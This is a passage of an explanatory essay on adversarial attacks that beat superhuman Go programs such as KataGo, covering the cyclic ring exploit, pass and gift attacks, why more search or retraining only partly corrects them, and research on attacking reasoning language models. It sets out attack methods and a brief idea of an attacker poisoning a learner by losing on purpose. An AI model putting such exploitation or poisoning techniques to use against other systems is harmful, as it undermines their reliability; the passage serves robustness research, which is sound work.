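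Wu gave ring positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, and all three misjudged them badly. The attack's low win rates against other programs are therefore probably not due to those programs judging rings better than KataGo does. A comment on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, an article about the attack, offers a better explanation, which is that the adversary has memorised particular sequences that lead KataGo into a ring. Another program may be no better at recognising the danger but choose differently among moves that all seem to win, and the memorised sequence then fails. If that is right, the cyclic attack uses both kinds of weakness. KataGo's predictable choices among seemingly equal moves help the adversary build the ring, and its misjudgment of the position lets the adversary capture it.

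A human can carry out the attack without the memorised sequences. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then played the attack himself, without a computer's help. He builds a small group where the program will surround it, loosely surrounds the program's ring of stones, and then fills in the ring's liberties while securing enough territory elsewhere. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on KGS, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team had set up. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits a move. Other players have since beaten FineArt, Sai and ELF OpenGo in the same way.

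One reader of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objected to calling these human victories, since the strategy came from a computer search that used a sizeable fraction of the compute spent training KataGo. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers and still get the credit when they win. Exploitability doesn't depend on who found the strategy, because it measures only how much the best reply would win. But the human games do suggest that the attack doesn't require an exact arrangement of stones, since a person could hardly have carried it out against several different programs if it did.

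### Two related attacks

Timbers and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time. Their attacker also used the opponent's own policy in its search and trained against an opponent whose search increased in steps. In Go, the attacker won 90% of games against their version of AlphaZero without search and 65% against the same program with 800 visits.

That victim's strength is hard to judge because the program is proprietary and has never played KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues compared it indirectly with other programs and got estimates ranging from the world's top 300 to slightly above the best human. A commenter on *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* pointed out that the victim's error about passing at the end of the game looks much like the one behind the pass attack.

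In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) changed the position directly by adding two moves to the board. They chose moves that hardly changed KataGo's estimate of the winning chances with 800 visits, but made it play badly with fewer than 50.

Wang and colleagues object that KataGo's network also takes the recent moves as input, and the altered record implies that KataGo has just made a poor move, which it might never do. They also object that an attacker who can dictate an opponent's moves has easier ways to win, such as making the opponent resign.

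Both objections are fair when applied to whether KataGo can lose this way in a real game, but they matter less to whether its network misjudges positions. To test for misjudgment, Wang and colleagues built their own artificial board, on which Black can always win by following a simple rule about which groups to connect. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. An opponent can exploit a misjudged position only if he can steer the game into it, as the cyclic adversary can.

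### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu's explanation of the blind spot starts with KataGo's convolutional network. Each layer updates every point on the board using only that point and its immediate neighbours, so information from further away travels one step per layer. Wu compares this to the children's game of telephone.

A natural way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals from stone to stone. If a stone receives a total of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own, it passes four to its western neighbour. This works for any group shaped like a tree, where the branches never rejoin, but in a ring the totals can travel back to where they started.

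The smallest closed loop in Go is a square of four stones, so it can stand in for a larger ring. Suppose the stones are A, B, C and D, going clockwise, and White occupies every point next to the square except one beside A and one beside C, so the group has two liberties. At each step, every stone adds its own liberties to the number it has just received from the stone behind it and passes the sum on clockwise. The same process runs anticlockwise. The estimate of the group's liberties at each stone is the stone's own liberties plus the two numbers arriving from its neighbours.

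After four steps, the number reaching A from each side is 2, which includes A's own liberty because the count has travelled all the way round. A's estimate is therefore 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. After eight steps it is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, and after twelve it is 13, although the board has not changed. If the four stones stood in a row with the same two liberties, A would receive a count of one liberty from its only neighbour and estimate 2, which is correct. More steps would not change this estimate, because no further liberties would be counted from the far end of the row.

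A programmer would fix the count by keeping a list of the points already visited. The network would need extra capacity to do something similar, and training does little to encourage this. Wu thinks that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. When one occurs in professional play, Go news usually reports it. He thinks the network can handle small loops because they are very common and a few layers are enough to recognise them.

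Wu's main evidence comes from editing positions. If he breaks the ring but leaves the inner group surrounded, the misjudgment consistently disappears. It makes no difference whether the ring's liberties are mostly inside or outside it. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had expressed doubt that miscounting could fully explain the misjudgment, since KataGo solves other problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu answered that this supports his view, because KataGo solves those problems when there is no large ring and fails when there is one.

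Wu's edits show that the ring matters, but not that the network adds up liberties in this way. KataGo's network also receives liberty counts as input from a separate hand-written routine, so it probably isn't miscounting quite so literally. But a group's survival depends on more than its present liberties, and the same kind of double counting could distort the network's judgment of whether the group will survive. Wu puts the chance that his account is broadly right at more than 70%, and he allows that the details may be wrong.

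### What happens inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the misjudgment inside KataGo. They prepared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones. The ring was closed in one position and broken in the other, but the groups' safety and the best next move were the same in both. They ran KataGo's network on each pair, without search, and compared the numbers it computed at each layer.

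The clearest difference between positions with a closed ring and positions with a broken one appeared at layer 26 of about 40. Each layer consists of 256 channels, which are grids of numbers the size of the board. In two or three of layer 26's channels, the numbers differed across the entire board. The same channels stood out when the researchers compared KataGo with a later version that had trained on ring positions. As a check, they compared two positions that both had a broken ring, and the difference vanished.

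The error may originate earlier, since the two versions of KataGo begin to diverge clearly at around layer 21. The comparison also doesn't prove that these channels cause the misjudgment. Testing that would require altering the channels and seeing whether KataGo's evaluation improved, and Wang and colleagues leave this test to future work.

KataGo's internal numbers differ sharply between a ring and a broken ring, so its blind spot is not simply a failure to tell them apart. It seems to lack a description of the ring that leads to the right conclusion about the ring's safety. That would fit with double counting, which should also produce unusual numbers whenever a loop closes.

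### A network without convolutions

If the blind spot comes from passing information between neighbouring points, a network that doesn't work that way might not have it. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, an architecture that can combine information from distant parts of the board in a single layer. They trained a 16-layer transformer entirely on games it played against itself, so that it could not pick up the error from a convolutional program.

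The resulting program was strong, though it was slower to train than a convolutional network. The researchers estimate that it matches the best humans when it searches 32,768 positions a move. *Vision transformer*, the project's page on this experiment, describes three games against professionals, of which the program won two using more search than that. It lost the first of its two games against Ryan Li after misplaying a complicated corner opening that has troubled other Go programs. It won the second, in which Li agreed to avoid that opening.

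The transformer also lost to the ring strategy. The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games, even though the transformer had 65,536 visits. In one of these games, the adversary had its inner group in place by move 49, and the transformer closed the ring around it at move 248. By move 283 the ring could not be saved, and the adversary captured it at move 335. Pelrine also beat the transformer by playing the same strategy himself.

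Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions are not the cause. They suspect self-play instead, because a program that plays only equal opponents may never explore the positions that would expose its errors. They leave open whether a much deeper transformer would do better. They also mention another team's hybrid of the two architectures, which handled a set of ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but still got some wrong.

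The experiment rules out the simplest architectural explanation, that only a convolutional network would make this mistake. The faulty count is still a possible explanation, because a transformer could also learn to add up liberties without checking for repeats, and nobody has shown how this one judges a group. The transformer had also trained for only 563 GPU-days, about 3.5% as many as KataGo, so some of its errors may come from a lack of training. Before the experiment, Wu had said that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

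The test does not count against the other half of Wu's explanation, the scarcity of rings, because the transformer's self-play games presumably contained few rings too. The effects of self-play and scarce data are hard to separate. Two copies of a program that misjudges rings as safe are unlikely to attack one, so the few rings that appear may survive and seem to confirm the mistake. One way to separate the effects would be to train a network on games between players who understand rings, while keeping rings just as rare. If the network still misjudged them, scarcity alone would be enough to explain the error.

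### Two situations that look the same

A small calculation shows why training does so little to remove such an error. Suppose a player represents two situations identically, although they need different actions. The first makes up 99.9% of training and the second 0.1%. The right action scores 1 and the wrong one 0.

Since the player cannot tell the situations apart, all it can choose is the probability q of taking the first action. Its average score in training is

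0.999q + 0.001(1 − q) = 0.001 + 0.998q

An adversary who can choose the situation will pick the one that is worse for the player, who then scores min(q, 1 − q).

| Player | Average score | Score against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the first action | 0.999 | 0 |
| Takes the first action 90% of the time | 0.899 | 0.1 |
| Takes each action half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tells the situations apart | 1 | 1 |

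Training for the best average score produces the strategy in the top row. Randomising helps against the adversary, but each point of protection lowers the average score by almost a full point, and the protection never exceeds 0.5. Mixing equally removes the whole weakness in rock-paper-scissors, but here it removes only half and makes the player's ordinary results much worse.

Showing the player the second situation more often doesn't help either if it still can't tell the two apart. Once the second situation made up more than half of training, the player would switch to always taking the second action. To score 1 in both columns, the player needs a finer representation that distinguishes the two situations. Learning it raises the average score by only 0.001, so a network with limited capacity can probably gain more by improving almost anything else.

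KataGo isn't quite this extreme, since its internal numbers do change when a ring closes. The adversary also can't simply choose the second situation and needs a couple of hundred moves to bring it about.

### Nim

A representation can also miss something that matters in every game. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Like Go, it is a game of perfect information.

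The perfect strategy is a short rule based on how many ones appear in each column when the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another. If every count is even, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise she can win by moving to a position where every count is even. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11 in binary, so each column contains two ones and the player to move loses. Heaps of 1, 2 and 4 are 001, 010 and 100, with a single one in each column, so she can win by reducing the 4 to a 3.

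A network cannot learn to judge Nim positions by getting parity (whether a number is odd or even) roughly right. Suppose each heap is equally likely to hold any number of counters from 0 to 7, and one heap is hidden. Exactly one of the eight possible sizes for the hidden heap makes the position lost, whatever the other heaps are, so the visible heaps give no information about who is winning. In Go, by contrast, a player who sees most of the board can usually make a good guess.

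Bei Zhou and Søren Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim in *Impartial Games: A Challenge for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The programs learned the game on small boards, but progress slowed dramatically as the boards got larger. Parity decides every position in Nim, so scarce examples cannot be the reason. KataGo's way of judging groups, by contrast, is right in nearly every game it plays, so training rarely corrects it. Nim has no comparable method that is usually right, and a program that hasn't learned parity plays badly from the start.

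## What more search can and cannot correct

KataGo searches ahead before each move, which can correct its network's misjudgment of a ring if the search goes far enough to play out the capture. Wang and colleagues point out that with unlimited search a program would never make a mistake. In practice, the amount of search needed varies enormously from one mistake to another. Thirty-two visits a move are enough to stop the pass attack, but in some positions with rings KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

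### One round of tree search

KataGo and AlphaZero use Monte Carlo tree search, which starts from the position on the board and builds a tree by adding one position at a time. Each round of the search has four steps.

The first step is selection. The program walks down the tree from the current position, and at each position it picks the move c with the highest score on this formula:

V(c) + α · P(c) · √N / (1 + n(c))

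V(c) is the average of all evaluations so far in the part of the tree that follows move c. P(c), the "prior", is the probability that the policy network assigns to c. N is the total number of visits to all moves from this position, n(c) is the number of visits to c, and α is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. On the opponent's turn, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's point of view.

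The walk ends when it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The program adds this position (expansion) and estimates its value with the value network (evaluation). If the game is over there, it uses the actual result instead. It then updates the average value of each position along the path (backing up).

Suppose a position has three moves, α is 1, and the search has made 100 visits:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
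|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.3 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The next visit goes to A. If it leads to a position that the network rates at −0.9, close to a certain loss, A's average drops only from 0.50 to 0.48. That still puts B ahead, so the following visit goes to B. A single bad evaluation like this matters mainly because it changes where the search goes next.

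### Why a refutation can wait a million visits

A move the search has never tried has no evaluations to average, so the program has to assign it a starting value. KataGo uses the average value of the current position minus a penalty, which grows as the search tries more of the moves that the policy network favours.

Suppose the move that refutes KataGo's plan has a prior of 0.0001 and a starting value 0.1 below the best move's average. On the scale from −1 to 1, that gap is five percentage points of winning chances. With α = 1, the neglected move's bonus is 0.0001 × √N, and the best move's own bonus is by now tiny. The search therefore first tries the refutation when

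0.0001 × √N > 0.1

which happens after about a million visits. In general, the wait is (gap / (α × prior))², so a move with a prior of 1% waits only about 100 visits and one with a prior of 0.001% waits 100 million. Real programs use different constants, but the square remains, and a policy network that dismisses a move ten times as firmly delays it a hundred times as long.

The million visits must also be to the position where the refutation is available. If that position is several moves into a line that gets 1% of the search, the search needs 100 million visits in total.

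One visit to the right move may not be enough, because capturing a ring takes several moves. If the network misjudges the ring, it rates the position after the first of these moves about as good for KataGo as the position after any other move. The selection rule then allocates visits roughly in proportion to the priors. An attacking move with a prior of 1% gets about one visit in a hundred, and a second such move gets about one in a hundred of those. Reaching the end of a line with three such moves takes around a million visits, and each additional one multiplies that number by a hundred, even if KataGo's own replies are obvious.

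### The same error in every evaluation

Averaging many evaluations reduces independent errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but it does not reduce an error they all share. The positions the search reaches before the capture all still contain the misread ring, so the network is likely to misjudge them in the same way.

Suppose KataGo's true chance of winning is 5%, but the network reads any position with the ring at about 95%, give or take 2 percentage points of random noise. The average of n evaluations then has an expected squared error of

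0.90² + 0.02²/n

More evaluations shrink only the second term, so the estimate becomes more consistent but gets no closer to the true value. After 100 evaluations, the average is still about 95%, with a typical scatter of 0.2 points. After 10,000, it is 95% with a scatter of 0.02 points.

Tree search does better than this once some of its lines reach the capture, because the ring is then off the board and the network can evaluate the position correctly. The selection rule also steers the search towards the opponent's best move. For example, the opponent might have two moves with equal priors, one leading to the capture and the other to a position that the network still misjudges. If values are measured as winning chances and α is 1, about 95 of the first 100 visits go to the capture, and KataGo's estimate of its own chances falls from 95% to about 10%. If the search instead sampled lines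 at random and a tenth of them ended in the capture, its average estimate would still be 86%.

This would explain why KataGo's confidence tends to collapse suddenly. Until the search finds the capture, nearly all its evaluations agree. Once it does, most later visits go to that line. In some games, Wang and colleagues saw KataGo's estimate swing wildly before it settled on a loss, while the adversary's estimate changed much more slowly.

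### When looking deeper makes decisions worse

Around 1980, Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found that looking further ahead leads to worse decisions in some mathematical models of games. Nau called this "pathology". Their models use minimax search, in which a program evaluates the positions at a fixed depth and works backwards from them, assuming that each side picks its best move.

A small version of the model shows how this happens. Every position has two moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. Suppose each position at the bottom has a 61.8% chance of being won, independently of the others. The proportion of won positions then stays the same at every level. Suppose also that the program has a 5% chance of misjudging each bottom position, again independently.

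In a lost position, both moves lead to positions won for the opponent. The program will mistake it for a win if it misreads either of them, which happens 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time. It misjudges won positions less often, since it usually has to misread one particular position to miss the win. Overall, the error rate rises from 5% at the bottom of the search to about 6.0% one move up, 7.3% two moves up and 10.6% four moves up. Choosing the best-looking move tends to select positions that the program has misread in its favour.

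Real chess programs play better when they search deeper, so the model must leave something out. Nau showed that the pathology can disappear when neighbouring positions tend to have similar true values, as they do in most real games. Judea Pearl's explanation was that some games can end early, and a search makes no evaluation error at a position where the game is over.

Errors about rings are shared, almost the reverse of the independent errors in the model, so deeper search neither multiplies them in this way nor removes them. Pearl's remedy still applies because a capture is close to a final result, and a search that reaches the capture no longer depends on the network's evaluation of the ring.

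### How the attacks fare against more search

The table below combines figures from Wang and colleagues, Tseng and colleagues and *Positional adversarial training*, a page of their project's game records. The later KataGo networks had trained on some earlier attacks. Each attacker is a program trained to beat the network it faces or a close relative of that network.

| Attack | Program attacked | Attacker's win rate, by the victim's visits per move |
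|---|---|---|
| Pass | KataGo, 2022 | 100% without search, 15.3% at 8, no success from 32 |
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 91% at 512, ineffective at high visits |
| Atari | KataGo after nine rounds of retraining | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 |
| Original cyclic | KataGo, 2022 | 97.3% at 4,096, 82% at 1 million, 72% at 10 million |
| Cyclic, adapted | KataGo, December 2023 | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 |
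| Cyclic, larger rings | KataGo, May 2024 | 56% at 65,536 |
| Cyclic, final adversary | KataGo after nine rounds of retraining | 42% at 65,536 |
| Cyclic, adapted | Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 |

In every available comparison, the victim does better with more search. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 visits. But the adversary, using only 600 visits, won 72% of games against KataGo at ten million visits, where each KataGo move takes more than an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. Giving the adversary more visits didn't help and may have hurt, so it doesn't seem to win by looking further ahead than KataGo.

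The results at a million and ten million visits come from only 50 games each. Their 95% confidence intervals are about 69% to 91% and about 58% to 84%, so the drop between these two settings could be due to chance. The drop from 97.3%, which comes from 1,000 games, is much less likely to be due to chance.

More search also helps KataGo much less against the adversary than in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues extrapolate that going from 1,600 visits to 80,000 adds about 834 Elo points to one KataGo network, or roughly 150 points per doubling. At that rate, going from 4,096 visits to ten million would add more than 1,600 points. Against the adversary, that increase cut the adversary's win rate from 97.3% to 72%, which corresponds to a gain of only about 460 points. The comparison is rough because the benefit of search may shrink at such high visit counts, and because KataGo had to run 1,024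 search threads in parallel to finish the games, which weakens its play somewhat.

The adversary's win rate could fall as KataGo searches more even if KataGo doesn't understand rings any better. Wang and colleagues list three other possible causes. The adversary assumes that KataGo plays without searching, an assumption that becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. KataGo's moves also become less like those the adversary saw in training. And KataGo might form fewer rings when it searches more.

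The first of these causes clearly matters. An older adversary lost some games when it modelled KataGo without search, but won every game when it ran KataGo's full search inside its own. Pelrine also reviewed the nine games that the final adversary lost to KataGo with a million visits. In five, the adversary reached a winning position and then blundered. In each case it found the right move once it modelled some of KataGo's search, with between 10 and 100,000 visits. Had it won all five games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%.

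### Errors that end soon

The pass attack is the easiest for search to correct. KataGo's network predicts with high confidence that passing is safe, but if the adversary also passes, the game ends and the program gets the exact score, so the search only has to look at one reply. At 8 visits it may not have tried that reply yet, or not often enough to change its decision, but by 32 visits it nearly always has. The adversary did better when it modelled KataGo's search exactly, winning 87.8% of games at 8 visits, but even then it won only 8% at 16 visits.

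The pass attack exploits a real misjudgment, but a tiny amount of search corrects it. A little search can correct even a misjudgment this severe if it ends within a move or two.

The gift attack takes slightly longer. The adversary arranges the stones so that KataGo can offer it two stones and recapture one. The offer gains KataGo nothing. Once the adversary takes the two stones, the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and the adversary uses the extra move to save a dead group by giving it a second eye.

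*Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. It offered two stones again at move 344, and three moves later a large dead group had come back to life. The same thing happened on the left side of the board at move 366 and decided the game.

Pelrine learned this attack and beat KataGo when it used a single visit, but his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He easily set up the positions, but KataGo didn't offer the stones. According to the project, the attack works only if KataGo searches the area just enough. If other parts of the board look much more valuable, KataGo plays there instead, and if it searches the offer too closely, it finds the bad outcome a few moves later. This balance has to be more precise at higher visit counts, and the trained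 adversary can achieve it at 512 visits but not at much higher counts.

### Errors that end too late

A player attacking a ring has more freedom, because the move that makes the capture unavoidable can come long before the capture itself. Wang and colleagues tested how much search KataGo needs to notice the danger in time. They took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits a move, had lost to an older version of the adversary. Pelrine found the last position in each game where KataGo could still have won, and the researchers gave KataGo more visits in those positions.

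| Visits | Positions where KataGo chose a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

This test removes the doubt about the win rates, because the ring is already on the board and the adversary makes no further choices. It is good evidence that search improves KataGo's decisions about rings themselves. The improvement wasn't entirely steady. In one position, KataGo found a winning move with 50,000 visits, switched to a move that settled nothing with 100,000, and returned to a winning move with 250,000. Two positions were still unsolved at 500,000 visits. KataGo chose a losing move in one and a move that only postponed the decision in the other.

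The older adversary had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits, while the final version trained against up to 131,072. To see whether the extra training had changed the traps, the researchers examined 25 wins by each adversary against KataGo with ten million visits. In each game, they counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to avoid the trap and the fastest possible capture. The average was 6.4 moves for the older adversary and 8.4 for the final one, a difference that would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time.

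Two extra moves include one more attacking move for the search to find. In the earlier calculation, one extra attacking move with a prior of 1% meant that the search needed a hundred times as many visits to reach the line. Six of the older adversary's traps were only three moves long, and five of these had stopped working by 500,000 visits. The sixth still worked against KataGo at a million visits but not at 2.5 million. All of the final adversary's traps in the sample were at least five moves long.

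The researchers then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion, about a hundred times what programs use in typical tournaments against each other. It chose a losing move in all five. Because the positions all came from lost games, the results don't show how often a billion visits would fail in general, but they do show that some of KataGo's mistakes remain even with far more search than is practical.

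Knowing that an attack involves a ring therefore isn't enough to predict whether search will stop it. The atari attack also captures a ring. It is named after the Go term for stones that the opponent could capture on the next move, because the adversary leaves many of its own stones in that state. This attack almost stopped working at 4,096 visits, while the final adversary from the nine rounds of retraining won 42% of its games against the same network at 65,536 visits. A third attack on this network also used a ring and failed at high visits. The atari adversary used less than 5% as much training computation as the network it attacked, compared with 26% for the final adversary, so longer training might have produced a version that worked against more search. But its progress had levelled off, and Tseng and colleagues can't say what longer training would have done.

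Human players can use the same idea deliberately. When Pelrine copied the attack with larger rings, he gave the groups surrounding the ring many liberties, so that KataGo would have to detect the danger early to escape. He succeeded on his third attempt, against KataGo with 4,096 visits. In a game using another version of the attack, he made the decisive threat look like an ordinary valuable capture elsewhere. The project suggests that KataGo pays less attention to the ring when a threatening move has another obvious purpose. He won that game at 512 visits after more than 20 failures, so it is only weak evidence for this explanation.

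### Search and predictable players

More search can correct some blind spots. In Go, it can also correct a predictable habit, provided the program judges the resulting positions correctly. Suppose a policy network gives a bad opening move a prior of 0.9 and a good one a prior of 0.05. An opponent who knows the program can prepare for the bad move.

If the value network correctly rates the position after the bad move at −0.4, the program soon stops playing that move. With α = 1 and a starting penalty of 0.1, the search tries the good move within 30 visits. If it finds a value of 0.2 there, it spends the next visits on the good move, which becomes the most visited after about 60 total visits. The habit disappears because the search has found a better move, which the program can play every time without any loss. If the network had wrongly rated the bad move as good, the same search would have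 confirmed the habit.

In rock-paper-scissors, looking ahead doesn't help a player randomize their moves. A search that treats the game as if the players moved in turn scores all three moves −1, because the opponent can see each move and beat it. The search then has no basis for choosing among them. If the program breaks the tie by taking the first move on its list, and that move is rock, it will always play rock.

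A search could instead use a model of the opponent. Against the habitual rock player from the earlier sections, it would correctly score paper highest, and more visits would only make that estimate more certain. The program would then play paper every time and lose a point a round to anyone who switches to scissors. Its exploitability would be 1, four times that of the habitual player.

A better evaluation would not fix this search, because all its numbers are already correct. The search fails because the value of a move depends on how often the opponent expects it, while ordinary tree search treats that value as fixed. A program that picks moves at random in proportion to their visits will mix to some extent, but the proportions reflect how the search divided its computation and need not match the equilibrium. Poker programs solve this by searching for mixed strategies for both players at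 once.

### Extra reasoning time in language models

A language model can also use more computation before answering, usually by writing out a longer chain of reasoning. Wang and colleagues note that a system can become more robust by simulating alternatives and reflecting on its own choices. They describe KataGo's search as a substantial form of both, but their attack still won most of its games.

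The first large test on language models had more hopeful results. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI subjected two of the company's early reasoning models to several kinds of attack and gave them more time to think. The attacks generally succeeded less often as reasoning time increased, and in many cases their success rate approached zero, even though the models had not been specially trained against them. However, more time helped less when the rules the models were supposed to follow were ambiguous, and some attacks worked by affecting how the model used its time.

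Later work found that longer reasoning helps only under some conditions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports a similar improvement in smaller, openly available models, as long as the attacker has no access to the chain of reasoning. With that access, longer reasoning makes the models less robust, because each extra step gives the attacker another opportunity. Outside the study of attacks, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which models give worse answers after longer reasoning, for instance because irrelevant details increasingly distract them.

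The comparison with Go is limited because a chain of reasoning isn't a tree search and usually has no final score to reach, but shared error could still be a problem. A model that checks its own answer uses the same network that produced it, so if it misinterprets the question, it may repeat the error at every step. Extra time should help most when the reasoning can use an independent check, such as a calculation or a clearly written rule. The exception for ambiguous rules fits this explanation, although the experiments didn't test it directly.

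## What adaptation during play and retraining can and cannot correct

A player can adapt only after finding out that something is going wrong. The habitual rock player gets a result after every round. Against an opponent who always throws paper, his average loss takes about 44 rounds to reach two standard deviations from zero, but he will probably notice the run of paper long before that, and he knows how to respond. KataGo, by contrast, gets no result until the game ends. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until a move or two before it loses the ring, when it is too late to save the ring.

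### When the warning arrives

Wang and colleagues used binary cross-entropy loss to measure how wrong these estimates were. This loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a prediction gave to the actual result. A player that gives itself a 99% chance of winning has a loss of 0.01 if it wins and 4.6 if it is beaten. A player that gives itself a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 either way.

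They averaged this loss over games in which KataGo used 4,096 visits a move. In games the adversary won, KataGo's loss was higher than in ordinary self-play for most of the game, and came close to that level only 40 to 50 moves before the end. Many of those last moves probably come after the ring is captured, because the capture doesn't end the game. In one game from *Positional adversarial training*, the adversary captured the ring at move 233 and the game lasted 382 moves.

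Nobody can calculate this loss until the result is known, so it is useless as a warning during the game, but between games it is a very strong one. If KataGo's 99% estimates were accurate and its games independent, its chance of losing three such games in a row would be one in a million. A player that recorded its estimates and results would have good reason to distrust its estimates after two or three such losses. The rock player's evidence is much noisier, but he knows the payoffs and can act on it immediately. KataGo's record would show that its estimates are wrong, but not that rings are the reason.

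### Working around a blind spot

A player can respond to a blind spot with a workaround, which changes what it does in the situations it misjudges, or with a repair, which changes the judgment itself. For example, a person who can't tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones can use a workaround and stop picking mushrooms, which keeps him safe even though he still can't tell them apart.

The rule that stopped the pass attack is a workaround that lets KataGo pass only when all its legal moves lie inside territory it cannot lose. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's main page of game records, games under this rule usually continue until every point on the board is settled. The computer scoring then has no stray stones to count against KataGo. The rule also largely stopped Edge, a hand-written attack that had won almost half its games as White against the unpatched KataGo.

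The rule seems to have weakened KataGo slightly. In direct matches against the unpatched version, the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits. Wang and colleagues call the two about equally strong, but if none of the games were drawn, the first result corresponds to a deficit of about 30 Elo points, and chance alone would rarely produce such a gap.

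The rule did not change KataGo's network, so the network presumably still misjudges the same positions. The rule also forced KataGo to keep playing in standoffs where passing is correct, and a later adversary learned to exploit this.

A similar rule for the cyclic attack might forbid KataGo from closing a large ring around enemy stones. A short program could detect such a move by checking which points the ring would cut off from the rest of the board. In the game from *Positional adversarial training* mentioned above, the rule would have blocked move 198, which closed KataGo's ring and made the loss of the ring unavoidable.

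But sometimes closing a ring is the only way to keep a group connected. An opponent who knew the rule could threaten to cut the group at the gap, and KataGo would have to allow the cut. A new adversary would probably learn to do this, just as the earlier one learned to set up standoffs. KataGo would still misjudge large groups that don't form a ring, which the adversary attacked earlier in its training. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues tested such a rule.

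### Remembering lost games

A player could also leave its network unchanged and keep a record of its past games. The simplest version stores each lost game and plays a different move if the same position comes up again. This works against an opponent that repeats itself exactly, but one different move early in the game makes every later position new.

A more useful memory would store corrected evaluations. When the search reached a position similar to a stored one, it would use the corrected value instead of the network's. Deciding which positions are similar is difficult, because the obvious measure, how closely the network's activations match, relies on the representation that caused the mistake. Such a comparison might still work for KataGo, because a few of its channels respond strongly when a ring closes, but someone would have to discover that those are the channels to compare.

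To correct an evaluation, the player also has to find where the game went wrong. In the typical game that Pelrine analysed, KataGo could still have saved its ring until almost 170 moves after the adversary began preparing the attack. The final result doesn't identify which of those moves were mistakes.

The player can find the losing move by working backwards from the capture. It searches the position just before the capture, marks it as lost if no defence works, and then searches the position before that. Each search can stop at a position already marked as lost, so it only has to look a little further than the previous one. KataGo's last chance to escape tends to come only a few moves before the fastest possible capture, so a player with time between games could probably trace most of its losses this way.

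After correcting its evaluation of one position, the player would still need to know what that position has in common with the next one it will misjudge. Suppose it has a list of 20 features that might explain its losses, such as an enemy group in the corner or a large group with few liberties. Each feature is present in half of all games by chance, and the real cause is present in every loss. After five losses, an average of 20/32, or about 0.6, irrelevant features will have appeared in all of them. After ten losses, the average is 0.02.

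A few games are therefore enough if the list contains "a large group that forms a ring". Otherwise, no number of games will help, and the player may settle on a feature that only tends to appear alongside the attack. *Early adversarial training*, another page of the project's records, reports that after KataGo trained against the first cyclic attack, a new version of the attack moved the ring from a corner of the board to the middle of one side. A player that had learned to beware of corners would have lost again.

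Human players already know what a ring is, or can learn it from one explanation. Tseng and colleagues say it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against the attack.

### Updating the network during an attack

Tseng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, online defences, which would keep updating the victim while an adversary learns to exploit it.

An online defence would remove one of the attacker's main advantages, unlimited practice against the same opponent. If KataGo changed every day, an attack trained against last month's version might no longer work. But the attacker could still practise in private against a recent copy and win the first game. The defence would then learn from that defeat if it could identify the cause, and the attacker would resume training its existing adversary, which would already have most of the skills it needed. An attacker that knew KataGo was learning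 from its games might also lose some on purpose to corrupt what it learned.

In test-time training, a system trains briefly on the case in front of it before answering. The closest example in Go is an experiment by David Wu, KataGo's creator, on a famous problem from the early 1700s. He describes it in *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI, and the Logic of Programming*, an interview that the Go website Go Magic published in March 2026.

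Problem 120 of the Igo Hatsuyōron collection fills the whole board. One side has a string of more than a dozen stones that the other side could capture at any time, but capturing them too early loses a larger fight. In ordinary games, capturing a large group is nearly always right when it's possible, so a normal Go program misjudges the problem badly. Wu trained a network on games that all started from this one position. About halfway through a week of training, the network began to find moves he hadn't seen in any human analysis. Volunteers continued the training for months and used the results to revise the accepted view of who wins and by how much.

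Wu also trained a network specifically for the small 9×9 board. According to *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, KataGo's release notes for the network, three powerful home graphics processors generated the training data over several months. Wu included many positions that the main network had misjudged. The new network was much better, but it still gave doubtful evaluations in many side variations.

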